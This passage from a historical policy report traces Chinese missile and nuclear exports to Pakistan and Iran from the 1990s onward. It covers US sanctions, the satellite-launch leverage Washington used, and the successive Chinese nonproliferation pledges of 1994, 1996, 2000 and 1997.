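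If Oehler was right, China broke the pledge as Baker had described it. China and Pakistan denied that any M-11s had gone to Pakistan. They did not argue that the sale was permitted, although China had never publicly agreed that the pledge covered the M-11 and did not yet accept that a missile advertised at less than 300 km could fall under the MTCR. When the first reports of complete missiles appeared in December 1992, some American officials suggested that China might have modified them to stay within the guidelines.

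Bush left the problem to Bill Clinton, who told Congress in May 1993 that his greatest concern about Chinese exports was the reported transfer in November 1992 of "M-11 missiles or related equipment". The penalty depended on whether China had sent missiles or related equipment. On 24 August 1993 the administration found that China had shipped equipment, and imposed two-year Category II sanctions on Pakistan's defence ministry and 11 Chinese entities, including the aerospace ministry, the national space agency, CPMIEC and Great Wall. China threatened in response to abandon its commitment to the MTCR.

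### Satellites as leverage

China bought few American weapons, so a ban on missile technology did it little direct harm. It had more to lose in satellite launches. A 1989 agreement allowed Great Wall to launch nine American-built satellites by the end of 1994, at prices comparable to those of Western competitors, or about $40–50 million for a launch to geostationary orbit. The two known payments for the M-11s total $98 million, roughly the price of two launches. Commercially, China was risking a larger business for a smaller one. Great Wall and CPMIEC came under the same aerospace ministry, which could have weighed one trade against the other.

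The MTCR's list did not include satellites, but it did include some of their components, which allowed Washington to restrict the launches. The Helms amendment extended the ban to the Chinese government's own space activities, so China could not avoid it by having another state body receive the components.

The sanctions gave Washington leverage, but they also hurt American companies. The Aerospace Industries Association complained within days that the sanctions blocked commercial products of no use to China's missile programme. Martin Marietta and Hughes Aircraft, which was negotiating satellite sales to China, pressed for an exemption. The Commerce Department supported them, and the National Security Council reviewed how the government was applying the sanctions. In November 1993 Hughes's chairman, Michael Armstrong, argued against the sanctions in a speech and said he had asked the president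 to review them.

Officials who opposed exempting satellites from the sanctions thought an exemption would significantly weaken American credibility. Those in favour cited exports and the need for Chinese help over North Korea's nuclear programme. The net cost to American business was uncertain, since a ban on Chinese launches would also send customers to American launch companies, as well as to Russian and European ones.

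The administration had signalled almost at once that it wanted to lift the sanctions. A week after it imposed them, Assistant Secretary of State Winston Lord said the United States was ready "at any time" to discuss lifting them. In September the national security adviser, Anthony Lake, told China's ambassador that Washington would negotiate a waiver but needed a more formal commitment than the one China made in 1991. Before Clinton met President Jiang Zemin in Seattle that November, his administration formally offered the waiver, and senior advisers reportedly favoured reading the law loosely enough to release two of seven satellites. Jiang agreed only to "discussions" and complained about the F-16s for Taiwan.

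The sanctions probably became a weaker deterrent because Chinese officials could see that the first round had lasted nine months and that Washington was trying to end the second almost as soon as it began.

### The 1994 statement and the missile factory

Serious negotiations began in September 1994. On 4 October Secretary of State Warren Christopher and Qian signed a joint statement, a firmer form of commitment than Baker's solo news conference. China agreed not to export ground-to-ground missiles "inherently capable" of carrying at least 500 kg for at least 300 km once the United States had waived the 1993 sanctions. The State Department's *Joint US-PRC Statement on Missile Proliferation* (1994) noted that China had accepted the American view of inherent capability, which disregards a missile's advertised range. China could therefore no longer claim that the M-11's range was too short for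 the commitment to apply.

On paper, China's ban was stricter than the MTCR. Members of the regime apply a strong presumption of denial to exports of such missiles, which allows rare exceptions, while China promised not to export them to anyone.

But the ban covered only complete missiles, and both times the United States had sanctioned China, it had done so over components and technology. The two governments reaffirmed their commitments to the MTCR's "guidelines and parameters", but did not make clear which version of the guidelines they meant. In 1993 the members had extended the presumption of denial to any missile intended to carry chemical or biological weapons, not just nuclear ones. The fact sheet described Chinese acceptance of the current guidelines as a goal.

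American officials also gave inconsistent accounts of whether China had accepted the MTCR's annex, the list of controlled items. The Congressional Research Service found that a 1996 State Department fact sheet described a Chinese commitment to the guidelines and annex, whereas a Senate committee reported in 2000 that the department had told Congress China accepted only the guidelines. The guidelines set out how strictly to treat an export, and the annex defines which items they apply to, so without the annex a Chinese official could promise restraint on missile technology and still decide that a particular machine tool or alloy did not count.

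The waiver took effect on 1 November 1994. Under Secretary Lynn Davis declared it "essential to the national security of the United States" in the State Department's *Waiver of Missile Technology Proliferation Sanctions on Foreign Persons* (1994). The sanctions on Pakistan's defence ministry stayed in place. The sanctions on China would have expired the following August, so the waiver ended them about ten months early.

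Within a year, in June 1995, the press reported a CIA finding that China had delivered parts suitable for M-11s in the previous three months. The following summer the Washington Post revealed a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment by US intelligence agencies, on a missile plant near Rawalpindi. China had reportedly provided blueprints and equipment, and construction had begun in 1995. The analysts agreed that the plant was for missiles above the MTCR's threshold but disagreed about whether it would make complete copies of the M-11 or only some of the main components.

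China called the report "entirely groundless". Pakistan's foreign minister also denied it, but said his country reserved the right to develop anything it needed for its defence. Vice President Al Gore acknowledged American concern about the plant in August 1996, and the defence secretary confirmed its existence in a November 1997 report. Kan notes that the plant was almost finished by late 1998 and was awaiting crucial equipment from China.

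The MTCR's guidelines prohibit the transfer of production facilities altogether, because a factory, unlike a batch of missiles, lets the buyer keep producing them after the supplier has stopped. The specific ban that China signed in 1994 did not mention production facilities. China may well have kept that ban, since the complete M-11s reported in Pakistan seem to have arrived before October 1994. By then Pakistan already had missiles and was turning to making its own, which required technology and equipment that the ban did not cover.

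### Eight years to a finding

In July 1995 the Washington Post reported that most of the intelligence community believed more than 30 M-11s were in storage crates at Sargodha air base in Pakistan. The evidence was intercepted communications, informants' reports and satellite photographs of the crates. No photograph showed a missile outside its crate. According to leaks a year later, the CIA and the National Intelligence Council had concluded more firmly that Pakistan had deployed the missiles and that Chinese technicians had assembled them there. Some policymakers disputed this.

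In March 1998 the State Department repeated that it had not determined that China had transferred any complete missiles. Oehler testified in June, and in July a commission led by Donald Rumsfeld, a former defence secretary, also reported that China had sent complete M-11s. On 9 September 1999 the CIA publicly confirmed for the first time that Pakistan had them. Five days later the State Department responded that sanctions needed a "high standard of evidence" and that it had still not decided whether Category I penalties were warranted.

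Some caution was reasonable, because the law requires proof that the seller knowingly took part in the trade, and the 1993 search of the *Yinhe* had shown that a confident report about a closed container could be wrong. But the agencies had several kinds of evidence about the crates, and China had no obvious reason to ship dozens of missile crates without missiles in them. By 1999, doubts about their contents could explain little of the delay.

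A finding that China had transferred complete missiles would have required the harsher Category I sanctions, which include a ban on all American munitions exports to China. In 1998 Congress moved satellites back to the Munitions List, the government's list of controlled military goods, so a Category I finding would also have stopped all exports of American satellites to China. Some observers believed that the administration avoided making a finding for this reason.

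The president could have made the finding and waived the sanctions on the same day. But until China offered a new promise, he would have had to tell Congress that he was excusing the sale of nuclear-capable missiles and getting nothing in return, which was probably harder to defend than delay.

If a report in the Far Eastern Economic Review is correct, Congress eventually forced the administration to decide on sanctions over the M-11. According to the report, Senator Helms, then chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, agreed in 1999 to let the Senate confirm Robert Einhorn as the State Department's senior nonproliferation official, and in return the administration agreed to decide within six months. The Senate confirmed Einhorn in November 1999. In February 2000 the administration suspended the licensing of American satellites for launch in China. *Washington to Sanction China, Pakistan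 for Missile Cooperation* (Wagner, 2001) cites an official who later said the suspension was meant to put pressure on China over missile exports.

### The pledge of November 2000

Einhorn and Gary Samore of the White House staff negotiated for months, and Clinton and Jiang approved the deal at a summit in Brunei. Both governments announced it on 21 November 2000. The United States found that Chinese entities had transferred Category I and Category II items to Pakistan, and Category II items to Iran. It waived the penalties on all the Chinese entities. It sanctioned the Pakistani and Iranian buyers, but earlier embargoes had left little to cut off. It also resumed licensing satellite launches and agreed to discuss extending a launch agreement that was about to expire.

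Even then, Washington did not say publicly that China had sold complete missiles. State Department spokesman Richard Boucher defined Category I as "complete missiles, their major subsystems, or their production facilities" and would not specify which of these China had supplied. The Rawalpindi plant alone could have justified the finding. The Congressional Research Service later wrote that the United States had found that China transferred complete M-11s, which agrees with what the CIA had already confirmed.

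In the pledge, reproduced in Disarmament Diplomacy's *China Missile Export & US Sanctions Announcements* (2000), China said it had "no intention to assist, in any way" any country in developing ballistic missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons, which it defined as missiles able to carry at least 500 kg at least 300 km. It promised to publish a list of missile-related items, including dual-use ones, and to require a licence for exporting them. Officials would consider who the buyer was and whether the goods might end up in a missile programme. They would apply "special scrutiny and caution" to exports to countries developing nuclear-capable missiles, even for items not on the list.

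| Pledge | Form | What it covered | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1991 to February 1992 | Foreign ministry statements and an unpublished letter | Missiles and missile technology, under the "existing" MTCR guidelines | Any public mention of the M-11; any definition of the controlled technology |
| October 1994 | Joint statement signed by both foreign ministers | A ban on complete ground-to-ground missiles, judged by inherent capability | Any specific ban on components, technology or factories |
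| November 2000 | Statement by a foreign ministry spokesperson | Help "in any way" with nuclear-capable ballistic missiles; a control list and licences | A date for the list; contracts already signed; cruise missiles |

The pledge of 2000 closed the largest gap in the 1994 ban, since "in any way" included parts, know-how and factories. But China had not yet published the controls needed to carry it out, and promised them only "at an early date". The pledge also did not provide for verification. When a reporter asked about verification at the briefing, Boucher could point only to further consultations (State Department 2000). He could not say whether the Chinese government had known about the past sales.

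*China Issues Missile Export Pledge; U.S. Says It Will Waive Sanctions* (Scoblic, 2000) discusses why China made its pledge when it did. One American official thought Beijing wanted to acknowledge the administration's work that autumn in getting Congress to grant China permanent normal trade relations. China may also have hoped to head off a bill by Senator Fred Thompson that would have required sanctions on Chinese weapons exporters. On the American side, an official said the pattern of transfers was becoming intolerable: "We were going to have to do something."

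### The sanctions of September 2001

China had still not published the promised list when new reports of shipments emerged in the summer of 2001. The Washington Post reported in July that the Bush administration had formally protested to China about missile exports. On 6 August the Washington Times cited intelligence officials who had counted 12 shipments that year of components for Pakistan's 750 km Shaheen-1 and 2,000 km Shaheen-2 missiles. A Chinese spokesman called this intelligence "fabricated out of thin air".

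The United States again made approval of satellite exports depend on China's answer. After visiting Beijing in late July, Secretary of State Colin Powell predicted an "indefinite delay" in approving them. Disarmament Diplomacy quotes his complaint that Chinese leaders knew what they had to tell him "and they didn't say it". Experts from both sides met on 23 August but did not settle the matter. On 1 September the United States imposed two-year Category II sanctions on China Metallurgical Equipment Corporation and on Pakistan's National Development Complex, which develops ballistic missiles.

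The State Department's *Imposition of Missile Proliferation Sanctions Against a Chinese Entity* (2001) shows how the Helms amendment worked. The metallurgical company launched no satellites, and Wagner describes it as privately owned. But because China had a non-market economy, the notice extended the sanctions to the government's own activities, including its space work, and barred them from receiving any item on the MTCR's list that the United States controlled as a munition. Satellites were classed as munitions by then, so the company's sale of missile parts stopped American satellites from being launched on Chinese rockets.

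China and the United States also disagreed about what the 2000 pledge covered. Kan reports that Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, said in early 2002 that China insisted on exempting contracts it had signed before making the pledge. If those contracts were exempt, the 12 shipments might have been legitimate. In January 2002, a State Department official said that Chinese transfers to Pakistan had been "inconsistent" with the agreement. Its text contains no such exemption. If China had always meant to honour old contracts, it had accepted a waiver for past sales while reserving the right to complete them.

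China published its missile export regulations and control list in August 2002, but this time the United States granted no early waiver, and the sanctions on the company ran for the full two years.

### Supplies since 2001

Chinese help had already moved from complete missiles to the means of making them. Kan cites reports from 1999 and 2000 of a second missile plant, special steel, guidance systems, and American-made metalworking presses that a Chinese company was suspected of passing to Pakistan. American intelligence told Congress that in late 2003 Chinese entities were helping Pakistan move towards serial production of short-range solid-fuel missiles and supporting its development of longer-range ones. In the last such report, which covered 2011, the agencies wrote that Chinese suppliers were still sending missile-related items but were "primarily private". The Congressional Research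 Service cautioned that the word "entities" could still include state companies or firms with official backing.

The United States returned to sanctions in October 2023, under an executive order that freezes a supplier's property in American jurisdiction. The State Department's *Designation of Three Entities Contributing to Ballistic Missile Proliferation* (2023) lists General Technology Limited of Hong Kong, Beijing Luo Luo Technology Development and Changzhou Utek Composite. General Technology had worked to supply brazing materials for joining missile components, according to ANI's *US sanctions 3 Chinese firms for supplying ballistic missile parts to Pakistan* (2023).

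In April 2024, the United States sanctioned three more Chinese companies and a Belarusian maker of launcher chassis. One of the Chinese companies, Xi'an Longde, had supplied filament-winding machines, according to Quwa's *Pakistan Missile News*. The machines wrap resin-coated fibre around a form to make light, strong rocket motor cases. Another, Granpect, supplied equipment for testing large-diameter motors, according to Atlas News' *U.S. Imposes Sanctions on Suppliers to Pakistan’s Ballistic Missile Program* (2024).

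In September 2024 the United States sanctioned the Beijing Research Institute of Automation for Machine Building Industry. RFE/RL's *U.S. Imposes Sanctions On Chinese Suppliers To Pakistan's Ballistic Missile Program* reports the accusation that the institute had worked with Pakistan to obtain equipment to test motors for the Shaheen-3 and Ababeel missiles, and potentially for larger ones.

On the same day, the United States used the missile law that it had applied to the M-11. The State Department's *Imposition of Missile Proliferation Sanctions on Three PRC Entities* (2024) again names Xi'an Longde, as well as another equipment maker; a Hong Kong company called Universal Enterprise; and a Chinese citizen, Luo Dongmei. It lists General Technology and Beijing Luo Luo as other names for Universal Enterprise. The United States therefore regarded two of the three companies sanctioned in 2023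 as a single supplier. Small traders like these can change names easily, and they have no launch business to lose. The notice bans imports from the suppliers but, unlike the 2001 notice, does not extend the penalties to the Chinese government's own activities.

In December 2024 the United States sanctioned the National Development Complex and three of its Pakistani suppliers. Davenport and Kimball (2025), in *U.S. Says Pakistan Developing Long-Range Missiles*, report that Jon Finer, the deputy national security adviser, called this the first time Washington had sanctioned a Pakistani state-owned body involved in missile development. However, Washington had already sanctioned the same organisation in September 2001. Finer said Pakistan was working on large rocket motors that could eventually let it hit targets as far away as the United States. Other officials estimated that Pakistan was several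 years to a decade away from having a long-range missile. They said it had turned down American proposals to share data from its missile tests and to limit the range of those tests.

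## Ring magnets for Pakistan's enrichment plant and the 1996 pledge

In the mid-1990s, while Washington and Beijing were arguing over missiles, a Chinese state company sold Pakistan about 5,000 ring magnets for its uranium centrifuges. The magnets cost about $70,000 in total. China had supplied Pakistan with a bomb design and enriched uranium before joining the NPT, but it shipped the magnets after joining, to a plant that international inspectors could not enter. The dispute that followed led China to pledge in May 1996 not to help plants closed to inspectors.

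### What the magnets were for

A gas centrifuge spins a thin-walled cylinder roughly a thousand times a second in a vacuum. The cylinder rests on a needle at the bottom. An ordinary bearing at the top would soon wear out, so designers use ring magnets, which hold the cylinder upright and take some of its weight without touching it.

A rough calculation shows what 5,000 magnets could do. Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units, and making enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb from natural uranium takes about 5,400 of them. Suppose each centrifuge needs two magnets and does 5 units of work a year, a plausible figure for Pakistan's second-generation machines:

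2,500 centrifuges × 5 units = 12,500 units a year, or about 2.3 bombs' worth

The price was therefore a poor guide to the magnets' military value. But Pakistan may not have used them to expand the plant. The trade journal Nucleonics Week reported that they were a "future reserve supply", which suggests they were spare parts. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Pledge by China Averts U.S. Sanctions* adds that American officials tacitly admitted Pakistan could make such magnets itself. China probably saved Pakistan time and trouble, but Pakistan could eventually have obtained the magnets without its help.

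### The sale and China's denials

The seller was the China Nuclear Energy Industry Corporation, the CNNC trading arm that US officials had linked to the heavy water broker Alfred Hempel in 1981. The company reportedly delivered the magnets to Khan's laboratory at Kahuta in three shipments between December 1994 and mid-1995, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Bill Gertz of the Washington Times first reported the ring magnet deal on 5 February 1996. He later wrote for the Hoover Institution that the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, had learned of it in December 1995. The State Department publicly confirmed the transfer in January 1997 but did not name the company or give the number of magnets.

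Chinese officials gave several incompatible answers. Gertz reports that CNNC told American diplomats in January 1996 that it had "no information". In February, Vice Foreign Minister Li Zhaoxing did not deny the sale but called it "peaceful nuclear cooperation". In March, a foreign ministry spokesman, Shen Guofang, said China had never sold Pakistan "any nuclear technology or equipment", although China was openly building Pakistan a power reactor at the time. In April, according to the Wisconsin Project's collection of Chinese statements, Shen called the magnet story one of the CIA's mistakes. In the negotiations, Chinese officials refused to confirm or deny the sale, but said that any such deal would have been too routine to interest senior leaders.

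### Whether the sale broke the treaty

Gary Milhollin, director of the Wisconsin Project, argued that China's sale of ring magnets to Pakistan violated the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Article III of the treaty forbids the export of specially designed enrichment equipment without safeguards, and Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta had none. According to testimony in Iran Watch's *Hearing on the Spread of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, the sale probably also broke Article I, which bans helping other states to acquire nuclear weapons.

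Chinese negotiators replied that ring magnets were not on the trigger list. The Americans conceded this but said the spirit of the treaty ruled out anything that would help a non-nuclear state build a bomb. They could have pressed the point harder, since Article I contains no list and forbids assistance "in any way". The trigger list is the Zangger Committee's interpretation of Article III, and China did not yet belong to the committee.

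A better defence for China was that both articles bind governments. If a company sold the magnets without the government's knowledge, it is less clear that China violated them, although the state owned the company and was responsible for controlling its exports. The Clinton administration never settled the question. In an answer published by the U.S. Congress (1996), it said that a finding about the magnets was "legally distinct" from a finding that China had violated the NPT, and that it had not made the latter finding.

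### Who approved the sale

The 1994 American act on export credit penalised only willful help, so Washington had to decide whether the Chinese government, and not just the company, had acted deliberately.

At a White House meeting, CIA director John Deutch reportedly said that Chinese officials "at some level" had probably approved the sale, and Defense Secretary William Perry agreed. Officials from the Commerce Department, the Treasury Department and the trade representative's office, the three agencies with the strongest interest in trade with China, objected that there was no solid proof.

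Robert Einhorn, then a deputy assistant secretary of state, defended the administration's conclusion before a Senate subcommittee in April 1997. He said it was "credible" that senior leaders had not known of the sale because it was small, the magnets were unsophisticated, and China's export system treated them as ordinary commercial goods (U.S. Senate, *Proliferation*, 1997).

But in his written statement Einhorn described the magnets as "custom-built". He also testified that specialised nuclear equipment seemed to need central approval in China, whereas dual-use goods often did not. His argument therefore holds only if Chinese officials classed a part made for centrifuges as an ordinary magnet. That is possible, since similar magnets are used in stereos and windscreen wipers. However, the seller was a nuclear trading company and the buyer an enrichment laboratory, so somebody at the trading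 company almost certainly knew what the magnets were for.

Deutch and Einhorn may both have been right, since an official inside the state nuclear corporation could have approved the sale without asking the cabinet. China told Washington that it had removed the official responsible, which Einhorn attributed to embarrassment over the publicity. The reported removal is hard to reconcile with China's claim that the sale was a CIA mistake.

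### The decision not to impose sanctions

Under sanctions, China would lose new financing from the Export-Import Bank, a US government agency that lends to foreign buyers of American goods or guarantees their loans. At the end of February 1996, Secretary of State Warren Christopher told the bank to suspend financing for deals in China for a month while he gathered more information. Gertz put the value of the threatened new loans at about $10 billion. Boeing and Westinghouse told the White House that sanctions would hurt their business.

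Einhorn testified that the United States acted for three months as if sanctions were in force and approved no Export-Import Bank loans to China. But the Congressional Research Service cites a report that by mid-April the bank had approved a loan guarantee for a sale of Boeing aircraft to China. The financial pressure was apparently shorter and weaker than Einhorn suggested.

The United States was also dealing with China on other issues. China had fired missiles into the waters near Taiwan in March, and the United States had sent two aircraft carriers. Christopher wanted Chinese support for peace talks on Korea, and the United States had to decide within days whether to impose trade sanctions over pirated software and films.

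On 10 May the State Department announced that it would not impose sanctions, saying there was "not a sufficient basis" for them. When Senator Carl Levin pressed him a year later, Einhorn agreed that the government had been unable to determine whether China had acted willfully, and had not concluded that it was innocent. Gertz therefore overstates the finding when he writes that Christopher cleared China of culpability.

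James Lilley, a former ambassador to Beijing, made the best practical argument for the decision. He thought it made no sense to withdraw $10–20 billion in loans over magnets he valued at about $50,000. But he told the same hearing that the administration should have penalised China for selling cruise missiles to Iran. Einhorn argued that the threat of sanctions often works better than sanctions themselves, because a government that has already been punished has less reason to bargain.

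Critics thought Washington had accepted a promise to do what China was already obliged to do. China had said since the 1980s that it required safeguards on its nuclear exports, and a treaty had obliged it to require them since 1992. Representative Nancy Pelosi objected that the bank could now finance deals with CNNC, whose subsidiary had sold the magnets. The decision also gave Beijing a reason not to look closely at what its companies sold, since not knowing about the magnet sale had protected it from a penalty.

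Officials had considered sanctions on CNNC alone. That would have fit the offence better than a general cut-off of loans or no penalty, though Westinghouse had deals pending with the company. Congress seems to have drawn a similar lesson later in 1996, when it added "persons" to the Export-Import Bank law so that a future case would not depend entirely on what a government had known.

### The words of the pledge

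A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman stated China's part of the deal on 11 May 1996: "China will not provide assistance to unsafeguarded nuclear facilities."

The 1996 pledge is broader than the NPT's export rule in one respect, because "assistance" can include an ordinary magnet or furnace that appears on no control list. Under the pledge, China could no longer defend a sale to Kahuta by saying that the item was not on the trigger list.

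The pledge's main weakness is that it covers only "facilities". A Chinese weapons scientist could advise Pakistani colleagues in a Beijing hotel, helping their programme without necessarily assisting a facility. Christopher told Congress on 15 May that China would no longer help unsafeguarded "programs", a wider term than China had used. Chinese rules narrowed this gap in 1997 by banning exchanges of staff and information with unsafeguarded facilities. In a joint statement with the United States that October, China extended the promise to "nuclear explosion programs".

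The pledge also did not mention ring magnets. Christopher said senior Chinese officials had explicitly confirmed that it covered them, and Under Secretary Peter Tarnoff called their assurances "absolutely binding". But Tarnoff acknowledged that the negotiating record consisted mainly of conversations, and China had reportedly rejected repeated requests to make the broader commitments in public. The agreement had no enforcement procedure, and it did not stop China from working with Iran, which had joined the NPT and accepted safeguards.

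### A furnace and a reactor

The pledge faced its first serious test within months. On 9 October 1996 the Washington Times described a CIA report, dated 14 September, on the sale of a "special industrial furnace" and "high-tech diagnostic equipment" to unsafeguarded facilities in Pakistan. According to Kan, the alleged seller was again the China Nuclear Energy Industry Corporation. High-temperature furnaces can melt and mould uranium or plutonium for weapons. The CIA reportedly thought that the sale had probably needed senior government approval and that Chinese officials planned to submit false papers about the equipment's destination.

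The State Department said the same day that it had not concluded that China had broken the May pledge. It did not address whether the equipment had left China before 11 May. An earlier shipping date would not fully answer the charge, because Chinese technicians were reportedly preparing to install the equipment in September, and installation is also assistance. The report may have been wrong, or China may have stopped the work when Washington complained, but the department gave neither explanation. According to a table the U.S. Senate subcommittee published the following April, the administration had made no formal determination in the case.

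The Washington Post reported that the equipment was for Khushab, where Pakistan was building a reactor to produce plutonium for weapons. Press reports since 1994 had raised suspicions that China was helping with the reactor, and Khan's letter mentions Chinese help with such a reactor but gives no date. The reactor reportedly started up in April 1998.

In 2000, former American officials told reporters they suspected that China had also equipped the secret plant at Khushab that made the reactor's heavy water. Clinton administration officials denied that China was involved, but admitted that they did not know where the plant had come from, according to the Congressional Research Service. Their denial is weak evidence because they could not identify the supplier, but the public case against China rests only on suspicion. Neither account shows that Chinese help continued after May 1996.

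### From "principal supplier" to a trading company

Official American assessments of China's role grew milder over time:

| Period or date | Assessment of Chinese help to Pakistan |
|---|---|
| Second half of 1996 | China was the "principal supplier" for Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme |
| 1998 | "Some contacts" continued between Chinese entities and the weapons programme |
| First half of 2001 | "Continued contacts" could not be ruled out |
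| February 2004 | Chinese entities "remain involved" with nuclear and missile programmes in Pakistan and Iran |
| 2011 | Chinese entities were associated with Pakistan's nuclear programmes |

The 1996 entry is the strongest evidence against China because it covers a half-year that fell entirely after the pledge, but the agencies did not separate deliveries under old contracts from new sales. The later entries are mostly compatible with the pledge as written, since contacts between people do not necessarily amount to help for a facility. The 2011 wording could even cover the power reactors that China was building in Pakistan under safeguards.

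Vice Admiral Lowell Jacoby, director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, gave the 2004 assessment. He added that "in some cases" the Chinese government did not know what the companies were doing. This implies that in other cases it did, but he did not distinguish nuclear work from missile work, or Pakistan from Iran.

On 28 March 2025, the United States accused a Chinese company of helping Pakistan's unsafeguarded nuclear work. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2025) names Zibo Topred International Trading Company Limited, along with 12 Pakistani firms. The listing requires suppliers to get a licence before sending these companies any item subject to US export rules. It does not prevent Zibo Topred from selling Chinese goods to Pakistan.

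The bureau did not disclose what the company had supplied, or when. It needed only "reasonable cause to believe" that the company had acted against American interests, a much easier test than the one Christopher faced in 1996. If the accusation is right, the company provided the kind of help that Beijing pledged in 1996 China would not give. The bureau did not accuse the Chinese government in the listing, and the Congressional Research Service reported in May 2026 that, according to official US sources, Beijing had ended its direct involvement in such transfers.

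It remains unclear how hard China tries to stop its companies. Einhorn told the senators in 1997 that a long failure to enforce export controls would become "a conscious act of neglect". Twenty years later Vann Van Diepen, another former State Department nonproliferation official, said that China had still not devoted enough effort or resources to stopping such exports, and that "over time it becomes a choice".

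## Nuclear cooperation with Iran and the 1997 pledge to end it

China's pledge of May 1996 did not affect its nuclear trade with Iran, because Iran had accepted safeguards on all its nuclear material in 1974. The United States wanted that trade stopped too. In October 1997 China promised not to start any new nuclear projects in Iran, and in return Bill Clinton agreed to let American companies sell reactors to China. China seems to have largely kept its word. But Iran already had Chinese plans for a plant that would feed its centrifuges, and Chinese uranium that it was hiding from inspectors.

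### What China supplied

Iran's nuclear programme stalled after the 1979 revolution. During the war with Iraq, air raids hit the two power reactors that a Siemens subsidiary was building at Bushehr, and Siemens abandoned them. Iran turned to new suppliers and signed nuclear cooperation protocols with China in 1985 and 1990, according to Iran Watch's *A History of Iran's Nuclear Program* (2023).

Some of the Chinese help was modest. Spector (1996), in *Chinese Assistance to Iran's Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missile Programs*, told a House committee that China had supplied several research reactors that could train Iranian specialists but were too small to help make material for a bomb. Chinese experts also helped explore the uranium deposit at Saghand in central Iran.

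The most important project was a uranium conversion plant at Isfahan. Such a plant converts yellowcake, the uranium powder produced by mines and mills, into hexafluoride, the form that centrifuges can enrich. Iran's atomic energy organisation signed the contract with CNNC on 9 January 1991, according to a paper from the organisation, *Nuclear Fuel Cycle Activities in Iran* (Saeidi, 2005). The plant was designed to produce 200 tons of uranium a year as hexafluoride, roughly what one large power reactor needs. Enriched to weapons grade, the same amount would be enough for about 30 bombs.

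Spector thought the plant ill-suited to Iran's civilian programme. He expected IAEA inspections to make it very hard to divert gas from Isfahan, but warned that Iran might use what it learned there to secretly build a second plant.

In 1992 China also announced plans to sell Iran two power reactors. It suspended the plans in late 1995, partly because of American diplomacy. Another reason was that China needed foreign components for the reactors, and Spector reports that France, Germany and Japan had apparently refused to supply them because of a Western embargo on nuclear trade with Iran.

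### The uranium that Iran did not declare

In 1991 China sent Iran 1.8 tons of natural uranium: 1,000 kg of hexafluoride, 400 kg of tetrafluoride and 400 kg of dioxide. "The supplier State" confirmed the shipment to the IAEA only after repeated enquiries, and Iran admitted it in February 2003. The IAEA described the case that June in *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003) without naming the supplier, but the Congressional Research Service cites a trade journal's report that it was China.

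Iran said it had not thought it needed to report so small a quantity. Its safeguards agreement requires advance notice of imports above one "effective kilogram", a unit that weights nuclear material by how useful it is. A kilogram of natural uranium counts as only one ten-thousandth of an effective kilogram. Allowing for the fluorine and oxygen in the three compounds, the sum is:

676 kg + 303 kg + 353 kg ≈ 1,330 kg of uranium

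1,330 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.13 effective kilograms

Iran was right that the import fell below the threshold, but the threshold determines only whether a country must give notice before the material arrives. A separate article requires countries to report all uranium pure enough for fuel or enrichment, whatever the amount. The IAEA found that Iran had broken its agreement by failing to declare the import, the later processing and the places where the work was done.

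China, by contrast, had not yet joined the NPT, so the treaty's export rule did not bind it. Even if it had joined, Iran's safeguards agreement already covered all nuclear material in the country and required Iran to report the delivery.

| Chinese help | Position under the NPT | What the IAEA knew |
|---|---|---|
| Research reactors | Allowed under safeguards | Apparently open to inspection |
| Uranium exploration | Allowed | Inspectors did not monitor ore |
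| Uranium compounds, 1991 | China not yet a party; Iran obliged to report them | Undeclared by Iran until 2003 |
| Isfahan conversion plant | Allowed under safeguards | Iran supplied design information in July 2000 |
| Two power reactors | Allowed under safeguards | Never built |

It is less clear how open China was with the inspectors. In a speech to fellow officials, Hassan Rouhani, then Iran's chief nuclear negotiator and later its president, said that Iran had failed to report some joint projects, and that the Chinese had told Iran they had reported all of them (Rouhani 2005, *Beyond the Challenges Facing Iran and IAEA Concerning the Nuclear Dossier*). If China had reported the uranium when it shipped it, the IAEA would hardly have needed to ask repeatedly. The Chinese may have been referring to their much later confirmation.

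In its June 2003 statement to the IAEA's board, Iran (2003) came close to admitting negligence but compared the shipment's 0.13 effective kilograms with the far larger amounts at which the agency sets its inspection goals. The shipment was too small for a weapon. Even if Iran could have extracted all the uranium-235 in it, the total would have been about 9.5 kg, well short of the 25 kg that the IAEA counts as a significant quantity.

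But Iran used the material for experiments, which do not require much uranium. It tested purification methods for Isfahan on some of the dioxide. In 2000 it turned most of the tetrafluoride into uranium metal, which puzzled the inspectors because none of its existing or planned reactors used metal fuel. Iran later admitted that it had wanted the metal partly for a secret programme to enrich uranium with lasers.

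The hexafluoride was the most sensitive part. In March 2003, IAEA inspectors noticed that one of the small cylinders was lighter than Iran had declared. Iran said that 1.9 kg of gas had escaped through leaking valves. That October, it acknowledged testing centrifuges with hexafluoride in 1999 and 2002 at the Kalaye Electric Company, a workshop in Tehran, and its officials then told IAEA experts that the missing gas had been used in those tests. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2004) records the admission, and the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Failed to Disclose Its Atomic Steps, Agency Says* identifies China as the source of the gas.

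Iran's first centrifuge tests with uranium therefore combined Chinese gas with a design from Khan's network. Nothing in the IAEA's account suggests that China knew about the tests, which began eight years after it delivered the gas. But China had sold a ton of centrifuge feed to a country with no declared enrichment plant and could reasonably have asked what it was for.

Iran kept using the Chinese gas after declaring it. In April 2006 Iran announced it had enriched uranium to 3.6 per cent, and the following month diplomats disclosed that it had used Chinese hexafluoride to speed up the work. According to the Congressional Research Service, an Iranian news agency confirmed this and said Iran had since switched to its own supplies. By then those supplies came from Isfahan.

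### What each side wanted

The Clinton administration asked China for more than the NPT required. Article IV of the treaty gives members a right to peaceful nuclear technology, but American officials believed that Iranian scientists would learn skills useful for a weapons programme even from inspected projects. Disarmament Diplomacy quotes James Rubin, the State Department's spokesman, as saying that Washington wanted to close off any such opportunity, "however permitted under international guidelines".

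China could reasonably object that the United States was asking it to deny Iran something the treaty promised, and that a country had less reason to accept inspections if it gained nothing in return. Later discoveries supported the American view. Iran had been hiding nuclear work from inspectors since the 1980s, and it used openly acquired plans for Isfahan alongside undeclared experiments.

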